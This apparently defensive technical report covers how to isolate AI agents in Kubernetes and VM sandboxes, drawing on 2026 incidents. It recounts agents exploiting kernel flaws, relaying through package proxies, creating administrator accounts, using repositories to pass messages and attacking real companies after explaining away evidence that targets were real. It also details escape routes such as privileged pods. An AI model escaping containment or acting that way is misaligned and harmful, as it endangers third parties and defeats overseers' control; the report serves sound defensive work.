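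Denying outbound traffic often breaks workloads because pods can no longer look up names. Operators can fix this by allowing lookups only to the cluster's own name service, rather than to any address. That service should not forward sandboxes' requests to the outside.

Network policies filter traffic by address and port, so they can control whether a sandbox may connect to a proxy, but not what it may ask the proxy to do. In May, a policy that allowed OpenAI's sandboxes to connect only to Artifactory would have been correct, but the agents would still have reached the internet through it. The relay's policies need at least as much care as the sandbox's.

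Besides being unreliable for pods that share their node's network, the standard policies have other gaps that an assessor should know about:

- They cannot name a website, only ranges of addresses, which may belong to many sites and can change. Some network plugins add rules based on names.
- They always allow traffic between a pod and the node it runs on, so a service listening on the node may be reachable.
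- They have no deny rules, so a broad policy that someone adds later will override the intention of a strict one.
- They do not log blocked connections, although some plugins can.

Depending on the plugin, existing connections may stay open after a policy changes. A responder who applies a stricter policy during an incident should restart the affected pods or check that their connections have closed.

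### Why the outer layer matters

Network policies are objects in the cluster, and anyone with sufficient permissions can delete them. Agents gained those permissions in one of OpenAI's clusters on 19 July. An agent that takes over a node may not need to delete the policies, because the network plugin normally enforces them on the node. An ordinary mistake, such as creating a namespace without a policy, has much the same effect as deleting one.

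A second layer should therefore sit outside the cluster, typically in the cloud provider's firewalls and routing. The safest arrangement gives the cluster's network no route to the internet at all. If some workloads need internet access, their traffic should go through a gateway that permits only named destinations. No identity in the cluster should be able to change these settings, because an agent that stole a credential with access to both layers could disable both. The settings belong in a separate cloud account managed by different people.

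The 9 July incident at OpenAI is good evidence for this approach. The agent controlled the virtual machine and could presumably have changed any restriction inside it, but the outbound controls still blocked its direct connection. The proxy lacked an equally strict barrier. A relay should have its own part of the network, with outbound rules that allow only the sites it needs and no route to other internal services. An agent that took over the relay could then reach only those few sites instead of the whole internet.

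Two layers also take more work to run. When a download fails, an engineer must find out which layer blocked it, and adding a site may require approval from two teams. Operators can reduce the delay by keeping both lists in version control and generating them from one reviewed request, provided that research workloads cannot reach the system that applies the changes.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It initially denied all outbound network access from its research containers. It also deleted the private links between the containers and the web cache. It blocked access to Artifactory and later removed the service from the research container environment.

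In the longer-term design OpenAI described in August, technical controls block high-risk or untrusted workloads from any direct or transitive internet access, except through a cached service for workflows that specifically need it. Other research workloads may also use the cached service, and OpenAI decides case by case whether they may fetch live pages. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that workloads can still reach.

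OpenAI puts one layer of network isolation at the sandbox and an independent one around the cluster. Further controls are meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or creating new ways out. An operator who wants the same protection has to deny research identities permission to edit network policies, start pods on a node's network, change firewall rules or routes, or create public load balancers or private links. The programs that manage the cluster need some of these permissions, so they should run where agents' code cannot.

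In October OpenAI went further and said it would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). This should remove the need to decide which websites are safe for those runs, but models will have to learn skills such as browsing from offline copies or simulations, which may prepare them less well for the real web.

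Isolation was still imperfect after these changes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's own red-teaming agents found new paths to the internet from offline environments with several layers of protection, as well as ways to communicate between isolated tasks. By November, OpenAI had concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

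## Separating untrusted code from the machine it runs on

A network policy restricts an agent only while the agent's code stays inside its sandbox. Code that takes control of the node can bypass the policy and read the secrets of every other pod on the node. Agents gained this kind of control at Hugging Face on 11 July 2026 and at OpenAI on 19 July, and at both companies they then created pods that could read a machine's own files.

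### What a container shares with its neighbours

Containers start quickly and use little extra memory because they don't run a second operating system. The node's kernel keeps them apart by showing each one only its own files, processes and network connections, and it limits how much memory and processor time each can use.

A program can do very little without making requests to the kernel, known as system calls. It needs them to open a file, start another program or send data, and all containers on a node make them to the same kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, with a huge amount of code behind them. If a flaw in that code lets a program alter the kernel's memory, the program can take full control of the node. It can then read the Secrets mounted in neighbouring pods, their service account tokens, the node's credentials and any files that earlier jobs left behind.

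*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) tested whether models could escape from containers in 18 scenarios, each with a known way out. Models reliably escaped through misconfigurations, but less often through flaws in the kernel or in the runtime, the software that starts containers. These results suggest fixing misconfigurations before investing in a stronger sandbox. Containing the newest models requires both, though, because OpenAI's agents exploited a kernel flaw four months after the results came out.

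### Three kinds of barrier

An operator can run an agent's code in an ordinary container, behind a user-space kernel such as gVisor, or in a small virtual machine.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Small virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What handles the code's system calls | The node's kernel | A substitute kernel, running as a normal program | A separate kernel inside the virtual machine |
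| What an agent must defeat to reach the node | The node's kernel | gVisor, and then the node's kernel | The software that runs the virtual machine, or the part of the node's kernel that supports it |
| Speed | Close to full speed | Slower when a task makes many system calls, as in installing packages | Close to full speed for calculation, often slower for files and networking |
| Memory | Very little extra | One extra kernel program per sandbox | A whole kernel per sandbox, plus memory set aside for it |
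| GPUs | Work normally | Work with certain drivers and functions | Depends on the product |

gVisor carries out most system calls itself and passes a limited set of requests to the node's kernel. It doesn't reproduce every feature of Linux, so some software fails. It also can't host an evaluation in which the agent has to exploit a flaw in a real Linux kernel, because the agent would be working against gVisor instead. Such an evaluation needs a virtual machine.

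Kubernetes' *Kata Containers Isolation* explains that Kata runs each sandbox in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. Kubernetes handles the sandbox like any other pod. Containers in the same pod share one virtual machine, so a container that holds credentials should not be in the agent's pod. Firecracker is one of the programs Kata can use to run its virtual machines.

*Agent Sandboxing*, a guide for developers, says that Firecracker starts in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory per machine. That start-up time adds 2.5 percent to a five-second command and makes no practical difference to a task that lasts hours. But these are old figures for a minimal machine, and they leave out the memory the agent's own software needs. If 1,000 sandboxes each get 2 GiB, Firecracker's share is under 5 GiB out of roughly 2,000. The slowdown from gVisor varies so much between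 tasks that a team should time its own tasks before choosing.

#### GPUs

A GPU needs a driver, a large piece of software that runs inside the kernel. Code in an ordinary container sends its GPU requests to the node's driver, and gVisor forwards many of them there too, so a flaw in the driver could still expose the node. Kata can assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which then runs its own driver. This is safer, but no other pod can use that GPU in the meantime, and the operator has to reset it before the next job. Firecracker omits support for most devices, including GPUs, to keep the program small.

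Most tasks don't need a GPU in the sandbox, because the agent's model runs on other machines. The main exceptions are tasks in which the agent trains a model. It makes sense to give those tasks a separate group of nodes and leave GPUs out of every other sandbox.

#### How well virtual machines hold

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an engineer's attempt to have an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber break out of a virtual machine. The engineer started the agent from the host because its attempts might crash the virtual machine. About an hour later, the host froze. The agent had written its own exploit for a flaw in the host's kernel that had become public a few weeks earlier, and the exploit crashed the host instead of taking it over. The engineer expected that the exploit would have succeeded with a little more work. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes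 By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment but still had vulnerabilities. Firecracker's small size may have helped, since it leaves an agent less code to attack.

OpenAI's experience is a little more encouraging. Two of its agents independently gained root access to the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July, but OpenAI doesn't report that either broke out of that machine. A virtual machine is the strongest of the three barriers against an agent that can find software flaws, but its host needs patching as urgently as any other node.

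### Pod settings that remove the barrier

Kubernetes lets whoever creates a pod switch off much of its isolation. Storage drivers and monitoring tools can legitimately need this, but a sandbox almost never does. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels. Privileged allows everything, Baseline forbids the best-known ways of gaining extra access, and Restricted keeps Baseline's rules and adds stricter ones.

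| Pod setting | What the code gains | Level that first forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | Nearly all of the node's devices and kernel features | Baseline |
| Host file mount | Some or all of the node's files | Baseline |
| Host networking | The node's own network connections | Baseline |
| Host process access | A view of everything running on the node | Baseline |
| Access to the container runtime's socket | The ability to start any container on the node, including a privileged one | Baseline |
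| Running as root | Administrator rights inside the container, which make many flaws easier to exploit | Restricted |

Other programs send commands to the runtime through its socket. The standards don't mention the socket by name, but it is a file on the node, so the ban on host file mounts covers it. That ban doesn't help if someone has also configured the runtime to listen on a network port.

Early on 12 July, an agent created a pod in one of Hugging Face's clusters with privileged mode, host networking, host process access and the node's files mounted. Kubernetes' Baseline pod security standard forbids all four. The podcast Dark Perimeter points out that this was a supported Kubernetes feature working as documented, so there was no flaw to patch.

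The Kubernetes Baseline policy is too weak for an agent's sandbox because it allows containers to run as root. It also accepts a pod with no system call filter, unless the pod explicitly turns the filter off. The Restricted policy requires a filter, prevents programs from gaining extra privileges after they start, and removes almost all the special powers that Linux can give a process. Restricted would probably have prevented the case at OpenAI in which an agent found that its browser had root privileges, if the browser was running in a Kubernetes pod.

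Agents often need root to install software. A team can install the software beforehand, or use user namespaces, a Linux feature that treats root inside the container as an ordinary user on the node. Root is also less dangerous inside a virtual machine, because it applies to that machine's own kernel. Kubernetes therefore doesn't recommend a single security level for all sandboxed pods. Mounting host files is still dangerous, because it gives the virtual machine access to the node's files.

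### How admission control rejects a privileged pod

RBAC would have approved any pod that Hugging Face's over-permissioned storage driver asked for, whatever the pod contained. Admission control examines the contents. For a namespace set to Baseline, it works like this:

1. The API server identifies the account from its token.
2. RBAC confirms that the account may create pods in the namespace.
3. Admission controllers intercept the request before the server stores anything, as Kubernetes (2021) describes. Some of them may change the pod first, for example by filling in missing settings.
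4. The Pod Security controller compares the pod with the Baseline rules and finds that it asks for privileged mode and the node's files.
5. The server rejects the whole pod and lists the settings that broke the rules. It never stores the pod, so the scheduler never assigns it to a node.

Checking for privileged containers takes almost no effort, but Kubernetes does not restrict them by default, according to a security benchmark that Trend Micro reproduces. Hugging Face has deployed stricter admission controls since the intrusion.

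#### Turning it on without breaking the cluster

The Pod Security controller reads the level from a label on the namespace. It can enforce the level, warn the person making the request, or only record violations in the audit log. A team that enforces Restricted everywhere on the first day will probably break its own monitoring. For example, the cluster rejects the pods of Dynatrace's monitoring program and storage driver for mounting host files and running in privileged mode. Kubernetes creates these pods automatically, so the rejection appears in a list of events that the team may not be reading. Warnings and audit records show in advance which pods would fail.

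Programs that need privileges should run in their own namespace, where very few accounts can create pods. iximiuz Labs, a training site, advises starting a security review when a vendor asks for its program to run in privileged mode, because most such programs can run without it.

#### What it misses

An exempt namespace weakens the check for the whole cluster if an account can create pods in every namespace. If Hugging Face had set most of its namespaces to Baseline, agents with the storage driver's permissions could still have created their pod in the exempt one, so the permission to create pods has to be narrow as well. A namespace with no label gets the cluster's default level, which is Privileged unless someone changes it. Many managed services don't let customers change it, so the template that creates namespaces should add the label.

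Anyone who can edit a namespace's label can also lower its security level. OpenAI's agents were cluster administrators on 19 July, so they could presumably have removed any such rule. Some managed services enforce their own ban on privileged pods, which would give better protection in that situation because the customer's administrators can't lift it.

The check also applies only when someone creates or changes a pod. On 11 July, agents at Hugging Face gained root access to a production node by entering a privileged workload that was already running. After turning on enforcement, an operator should list the existing pods that break the rules and replace them. An agent that controls a node can start containers there without going through the API server.

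### The unpatched kernel at OpenAI

On 19 July, agents working inside a container of OpenAI's package proxy noticed that the node's Linux kernel had a recent, publicly known flaw. They downloaded an exploit, adapted it to the machine and gained root access to the node on their way to becoming administrators of the cluster. The first privileged pod they created failed to open a copy of a node's disk, but a second soon succeeded.

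This kernel flaw already had a patch, which would have stopped the exploit, although the agents might have found another. OpenAI doesn't say how long the patch had been available, so it is hard to judge how serious the lapse was. Leaving a month-old patch uninstalled would be ordinary neglect, but few organisations would have installed one released the day before. The node appears to have been serving the package proxy, so a long training job probably didn't delay the update.

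Flaws of this kind are common. Intruder's *CVE-2026-46300* (2026) describes one from May that lets an ordinary user become root. It was the third the same researcher had found in one area of the Linux kernel, and an exploit was already public. The Trail of Bits test suggests that the lack of a public exploit is no longer a good reason to wait, because an agent can write one.

Operators also depend on the companies that package Linux to release security fixes. Atlas' *Linux's October 2026 TCP Use-After-Free* (2026) reports that Linux's developers fixed a flaw in its networking code on 15 October, but two weeks later neither Ubuntu nor Red Hat had released a corrected kernel. The flaw is rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity and can let an attacker take over a machine from across the network. Red Hat released its fix in November while Ubuntu was still testing fixes for three of its versions, according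 to The Hacker News' *Red Hat Patches 9.8-Rated Linux TCP RCE Flaw While Ubuntu Releases Fixes* (2026). Until a fix is released, an operator may be able to turn off the affected feature or build a corrected kernel. If neither is possible, the safest course is to pause the evaluations most likely to exploit the flaw.

### How quickly GPU nodes can be patched

A new kernel normally takes effect only after a restart. Live patching can fix some flaws in a running kernel, but not all of them. On GPU nodes, the driver also has to work with the new kernel, so engineers need to test the two together.

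Restarts are harder during large training runs because the nodes work in step, so if one stops, the others usually have to wait. Restarting nodes one at a time works well for web servers but could interrupt a training run hundreds of times. It is better to stop the whole run just after it saves its progress, restart every node at once, and continue.

Suppose a run uses 500 GPU nodes and stopping to install updates takes 40 minutes. Each stop loses about 333 node-hours, and stopping every two weeks loses about 0.2 percent of the run's time. The greater worry is that some machines won't come back or that a new driver will slow the job down. Testing the update on a few nodes and keeping some spares reduce both risks. A team that patches this way can install most fixes within two weeks, and an urgent one within a day or so if it is willing to stop early.

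Operators can patch the kernel much faster on nodes that run only sandboxes. The operator starts new nodes with the patched kernel, sends all new sandboxes there and deletes the old nodes as they empty. If sandboxes last only minutes, this can finish within hours. Some evaluations run for days, so the operator needs a deadline after which it stops the remaining agents.

These differences justify separate deadlines. Nodes that run agents' code should get a fix for a flaw like July's within about a day, because the agent can already exploit it. A GPU node that runs only reviewed training code can usually wait for the next planned stop. October's flaw is an exception because an attacker could exploit it over the network without first running anything on the node. GPU nodes also need that fix urgently, unless the network blocks agents from connecting to them.

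### What else runs on the node

Any barrier may eventually fail, so it matters what an agent could then find on the node. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents stole tokens for its software-building system from the files of a compromised worker. In its timeline, OpenAI puts the theft at 14:43, more than an hour before the agents gained root access to the node, and doesn't explain how they read the files. However they did it, nodes that agents can attack are a bad place to keep such tokens.

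The simplest protection is to give untrusted code its own nodes. In Kubernetes this takes two settings. A taint on the nodes keeps away pods that don't explicitly tolerate it, so other teams' pods don't end up beside the sandbox. A node selector on the sandbox makes it run only on those nodes, so it can't end up beside a database somewhere else. Whoever creates a pod can write its tolerations and node selector, so admission control should add or check them.

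Some programs run on every node, including nodes that run untrusted code. These programs typically collect logs, attach storage or manage the network, and each may have a service account token that an agent with root access could take. According to Delinea, agents at Hugging Face obtained the storage driver's tokens this way. An operator should list these programs for the sandbox nodes, remove those that aren't needed there and limit what the rest can do beyond their own node.

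Services that agents can connect to should also run on separate nodes, preferably under gVisor or in a virtual machine. The container that the agents escaped on 19 July belonged to the package proxy and was never meant to run an agent's code. Putting only the sandboxes in virtual machines would have left that container just as exposed.

Dedicated nodes cost money even when idle, and giving every run its own would cost more. A reasonable compromise is to let ordinary runs share a group of sandbox nodes and to give hacking evaluations nodes that no other run uses. Deleting those nodes afterwards also removes anything an agent left behind. After intrusions into their systems, OpenAI reinstalled the nodes it knew agents had compromised, and Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised nodes.

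### Tools for agent sandboxes

Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes project, creates and manages sandboxes that keep their identity and data over a long session. Kubernetes describes it as an orchestrator that leaves isolation to gVisor or Kata, so installing it doesn't separate anything until someone sets up one of the two. According to Kata Containers, Agent Sandbox's developers chose gVisor and Kata for their popularity and strong communities, which is a fair reason but little evidence of how well either one contains a capable agent.

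One field in the pod's settings selects the barrier. If an engineer leaves it out, the pod will normally run as an ordinary container. The agent's task will work just as well, so nobody is likely to notice. The Pod Security Standards don't check this field. The project's admission policy requires gVisor, and a team that uses Kata needs an equivalent rule.

Google, which helped to build Agent Sandbox, tries to reduce the wait for a sandbox by keeping a pool of them already running. *Kubernetes Agent Sandbox*, a summary of its features, reports that the pool can hand out 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster, 90 percent of them within 200 milliseconds. At that rate, a run with 30,000 agents would have all its sandboxes in 100 seconds if the pool didn't run out. Because these sandboxes are already running, the figures don't show how fast gVisor or Kata starts. An assessor should also confirm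 that used sandboxes never go back into the pool, because the next agent could find what the last one left behind.

Google's managed service can save a running pod and restore it later, including pods with GPUs. TechInformed reports that this cuts start-up time from minutes to seconds. It might also make patching easier, because an operator could save long-running agents, replace the node and resume them. But the saved copy contains the pod's memory, so it needs the same protection as any secret the pod was using.

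Inspect, the evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lets researchers choose where an agent's commands run, such as in a Docker container on their own machine, a Kubernetes pod or a virtual machine. Docker is convenient for writing a task, but by default only the shared kernel separates the agent from a machine that may hold the researcher's passwords. When AISI tests whether models can escape containers, it puts each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container still has to break out of the virtual machine. A laboratory could use the same setup for any evaluation of hacking ability, and an Inspect add-on released with the escape study provides the virtual machines.

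OpenAI made a similar change on 20 July, when it required every workload in its research container service to use a small virtual machine. It hasn't said which product it uses or how much the change slowed its research. The longer-term design it described in August requires virtual machines for "high-risk or untrusted model code", so someone has to decide which code qualifies. The subject of a task is a poor guide to whether its code is risky. In May, the first agent known to have attacked OpenAI's package proxy was trying to fill in a spreadsheet.

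## Checking that isolation is real, and who answers for it

A virtual machine cannot isolate an agent if someone has left the machine connected to the internet. The Claude models that reached real systems during supposedly offline tests did not have to break out of a sandbox, because the machines they used had an open internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about.

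### Anthropic's four incidents

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By 24 July it had found three incidents across six runs. All three involved test environments belonging to Irregular, a company that assesses models' hacking skills for AI laboratories before release.

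Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the agent in its prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, with the same cause.

| Model | What led the agent outside | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (one run) | It was unable to abort its task | Broke into third parties' systems |
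| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It had trouble reaching its simulated target and found a real company with the same name | Took credentials, entered a database holding several hundred rows of production data, and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | It saw a chance to supply software that the simulated company would install | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and used credentials from a system that installed it to enter a security company's database |
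| Internal research model (one run) | It could not reach its simulated target | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

The first review missed the January incident because Anthropic had relied on agents to search for relevant transcripts, and the agents overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring, although a search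 that finds four known incidents could still miss an unfamiliar kind.

Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so a laboratory can't count on victims to tell it that its isolation has failed.

### One run in 23,500

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The figure leaves out the January run, which came from transcripts outside the first count. It also averages over very different tasks, and four of the six runs used the same scenario.

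A rate this low still produces intrusions because laboratories run many tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says testing before a release typically involves at least thousands of simulations. If every run carried the same independent risk of one in 23,500, a batch of 10,000 would have about a 35 percent chance of causing at least one intrusion. A low rate also does not limit the damage from a single run. The package that Mythos 5 published was online for roughly an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

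The average is also a poor guide to how an agent behaves when it has a hard task and internet access. When the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access, 10 of its 122 runs went out of bounds, or about one in 12. In most of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, the agent probably never had both a hard task and internet access.

Reviewing transcripts is a poor way to find a fault like this. Someone who read a random 1 percent of the 141,006 would have had only a 6 percent chance of seeing any of the six runs. Irregular adds that the trouble usually began late in a simulation, often after hundreds of steps, and that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the agent is meant to make. The open connection was presumably there from the start of every run in the affected environments, so one attempt to connect to an outside server would have revealed it before any agent found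 it.

### Why the agents' judgement was no backstop

The agents saw plenty of evidence that their surroundings were real, and mostly explained it away. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities for its secure connections, though they were genuine, and partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. When automated scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

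Anthropic later showed individual outputs from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Evidently the model could interpret the outputs correctly, but it interpreted them differently when it had a task to finish.

The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was on a full replica. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped the attack at once, which Anthropic presented in July as a hopeful sign. But when researchers reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so the stop may have been luck.

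Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable from the exercise network and the names matched. None of the four prompts stated which systems were in scope. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The wording of the prompts probably made things worse. An agent that believes it has no internet access can conclude that everything it reaches is fake, which gives it a reason to attack real systems if the isolation fails. Anthropic now asks its partners to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the agent finds an open connection.

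But better wording will not be enough for every model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, ran simulated versions of the UK institute's test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but weaker results. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

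### The same fault at other laboratories

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. CTV News reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had given the model unintended internet access. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Google made a similar disclosure in September. During an Irregular test in May, its Gemini model had guessed its way into protected systems and reached three websites that it treated as within the test's scope, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

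OpenAI's case shows how a second, seemingly harmless mistake can determine who is harmed by the first. The environment was open to the internet, and the fictional company that the model had to attack shared its name with a real domain. OpenAI (2026) says its model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate it. Irregular normally checks that a fictional name is not in use, but it missed this little-known domain. Irregular had also given the models the internal addresses of the simulated target, but this did not amount to an instruction to stay there.

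Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular may be counting only the name collision, which several of its customers encountered. For a laboratory that uses outside testers, the larger concern is that one supplier's fault affected four developers, each of which could have found it with its own test.

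#### A test that was meant to be online

An isolation test would not have helped the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), because it would have found only the access that the institute intended. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents had internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. The institute ran its challenge with seven models and counted 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. No agent attacked the institute's own systems.

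The agents had instructions about which simulated networks to attack, but none about using the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits. Other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so fixing the prompt would have prevented only some of the misbehavior.

Narrower controls might have helped more. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its simulated networks. Allowing downloads but blocking account creation and uploads would have made the attempt to plant code on GitHub much harder, but it would also have made the test less realistic, since real attackers create accounts. The institute had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough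 as models became more capable. Open internet access was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### How to check isolation

The check begins with a written list, because nobody can test a phrase like "no internet access" until someone has said what it covers. For an offline evaluation on a Kubernetes cluster, the list of things the sandbox must not reach would normally include:

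- a server on the public internet that the laboratory owns, by name and by numeric address;
- outside name servers, including through the cluster's own name service;
- the metadata service;
- the Kubernetes API server;
- other runs' sandboxes, and the partner's own office and production networks;
- any outside address, through each package server, cache or other relay that the sandbox can use.

Testing isolation only by trying to connect to hosts by name is a common mistake. If name lookups are broken, every attempt fails, and the network looks isolated even when it is open.

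The list should also include something the sandbox must be able to reach, such as the task's own target. Otherwise, a test program that crashes or never starts would appear to pass because it makes no forbidden connections.

#### Before the run

The test has to run from a pod with the same namespace, labels, service account and node type as the agent's sandbox. Network policies select pods by label and namespace, so a test from an engineer's laptop or an administrator's pod can give a different result. The test pod should be separate from the agent's container because the agent could interfere with a test run inside it.

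Testing against a server that the laboratory owns avoids bothering strangers and lets the laboratory check for a connection at both ends. If a connection reaches the server, the isolation has failed, even if the test pod reports that it was blocked.

This takes seconds, so a platform can do it before every run. Anthropic also asks its partners to run a slower test, in which the model they are about to evaluate looks for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the test closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This is too much work for every run, but it suits a new environment or a more capable model.

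Fictional domain names need checking too, because someone may register them later. Irregular plans to revalidate its evaluations before each run for this reason. A tester could avoid the problem by registering the name first, or by using an ending that internet standards reserve for testing and nobody can register. But a reserved ending would make the exercise less convincing.

#### During the run

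The result of the first isolation check can go out of date during a run, because Kubernetes may start replacement pods on other nodes, or an engineer may change a firewall rule while fixing a problem for someone else. Anthropic's seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for either to happen.

Testing the isolation every ten minutes would take 204 tests over 34 hours and would limit an accidental opening to about ten minutes plus the time it takes to stop the agent. At Irregular, the earliest known intrusion was in January, and nobody noticed the open connection until July.

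#### When the result is bad or missing

The system should fail closed, treating a missing or unclear result as a failure and not letting the run start or continue. Otherwise, the check can stop working without anyone noticing.

Failing closed will sometimes stop a healthy run. If an ordinary glitch causes one test in a thousand to return nothing, a run with 204 tests has about an 18 percent chance of at least one interruption. Pausing the agent and repeating the test keeps the interruption short, because the run can resume within a minute if the second result is good. But a confirmed connection to the outside should end the run, since the agent may already have used it.

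#### After a change

Any change to the network policies, network plugin, firewall, container image or node type calls for a new isolation test before the next run, as does adding a relay or a link between networks. The easiest way to enforce this is to record the configuration with each test result and block any run whose configuration doesn't match the one tested.

A new model is also a reason to review the list, even if nothing in the cluster has changed. The UK institute had for years judged its settings acceptable for weaker models. An exception that allows internet access should therefore specify the model it covers.

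### What a passing test does not show

A test that tried only direct connections from the sandboxes would probably have passed at OpenAI in July, because OpenAI's agents got out through the package proxy. The list above includes every relay because of this kind of indirect access.

Even a test of the relay would have been falsely reassuring, because the rebuilt proxy refused outside requests at first, but agents soon got through it by another route. A test can cover only the routes its designers thought of, which by definition exclude a zero-day. Someone recording a pass carefully would write that certain routes were closed from a certain pod at a certain time, not that the sandbox is isolated.

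A model's failed escape attempt is evidence only about that model and the effort it was allowed. An agent with a larger budget, or a thousand agents that can share discoveries, might do better. Anthropic's review of its recent internal evaluations found no model that had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden external resources. The review did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. An operator who tested only for escapes would have missed the misconfigurations.

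### Who configures, who verifies and who can stop

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to say that a misunderstanding left the environment connected and that the models did not "escape". Irregular calls the access unintentional, but also argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential to a realistic test. Nobody has publicly explained whether an engineer made a mistake or the two companies had different set-ups in mind. A connection test would catch either problem, while a written agreement helps mainly with the second.

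Deadlines add to the risk. Irregular says a typical evaluation has to be finished within about 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for two companies to compare assumptions. The contract should settle those assumptions beforehand.

| Duty | Who should have it | What the contract should say |
|---|---|---|
| Configure the environment | The partner, if it runs the machines | Which connections are open in each evaluation, and who approved any internet access |
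| Set the scope | The laboratory and the partner together | Targets, permitted actions and forbidden systems, in words that go into the prompt |
| Verify the isolation | Someone who did not configure it | Which tests must pass, how recently, and who receives the results |
| Handle credentials | Whoever issued them | Where each key may be stored, and when it expires |
| Stop the run | Either party, without the other's consent | Events that require a stop, and who is on call |
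| Report an incident | Whoever discovers it | A deadline in hours, and who must hear, including the partner's other customers |

Verification is the weak spot in Anthropic's guidance. The guidance requires a configuration check before every evaluation but does not specify who should do it, and it leaves the partner to probe the sandbox. A partner that checks its own work may repeat the assumption that caused the fault. The laboratory can verify isolation remotely by supplying the test program and owning the outside server that the program tries to reach. The result can come back over the connection to the model, the only outside link the guidance allows.

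Both parties need their own means of stopping a run. The laboratory can refuse further requests to the model, so the agent cannot choose another action. The partner can disconnect the machines, which also stops any programs the agent left running on them. Neither can recall what has already gone out, such as the package on PyPI. At the UK institute, staff ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

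The agent should also have a way to stop. In the January incident, the model broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. A command that ends the run and records the reason would take so little effort to add that it would be worthwhile even if many agents never used it.

Notification was slow in places. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July. The UK institute discovered its incident on 28 July, and OpenAI learned of its model's part in it on 3 August. Investigators need time to establish the facts, but another customer of the same partner can pause its tests as soon as it knows that an environment may be open. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts, which would remove one cause of delay.

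A laboratory remains responsible even when it contracts out some of the work. After Meta blamed Irregular's error, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent a letter questioning Meta's own containment and anomaly detection, and how the company authorised tests with reduced safeguards. The questions seem fair, because the developer supplies the model and agrees to run it with its safeguards off. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is the safer assumption for a partner too, since either company could have prevented the intrusions by itself.

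### What Anthropic and Irregular changed

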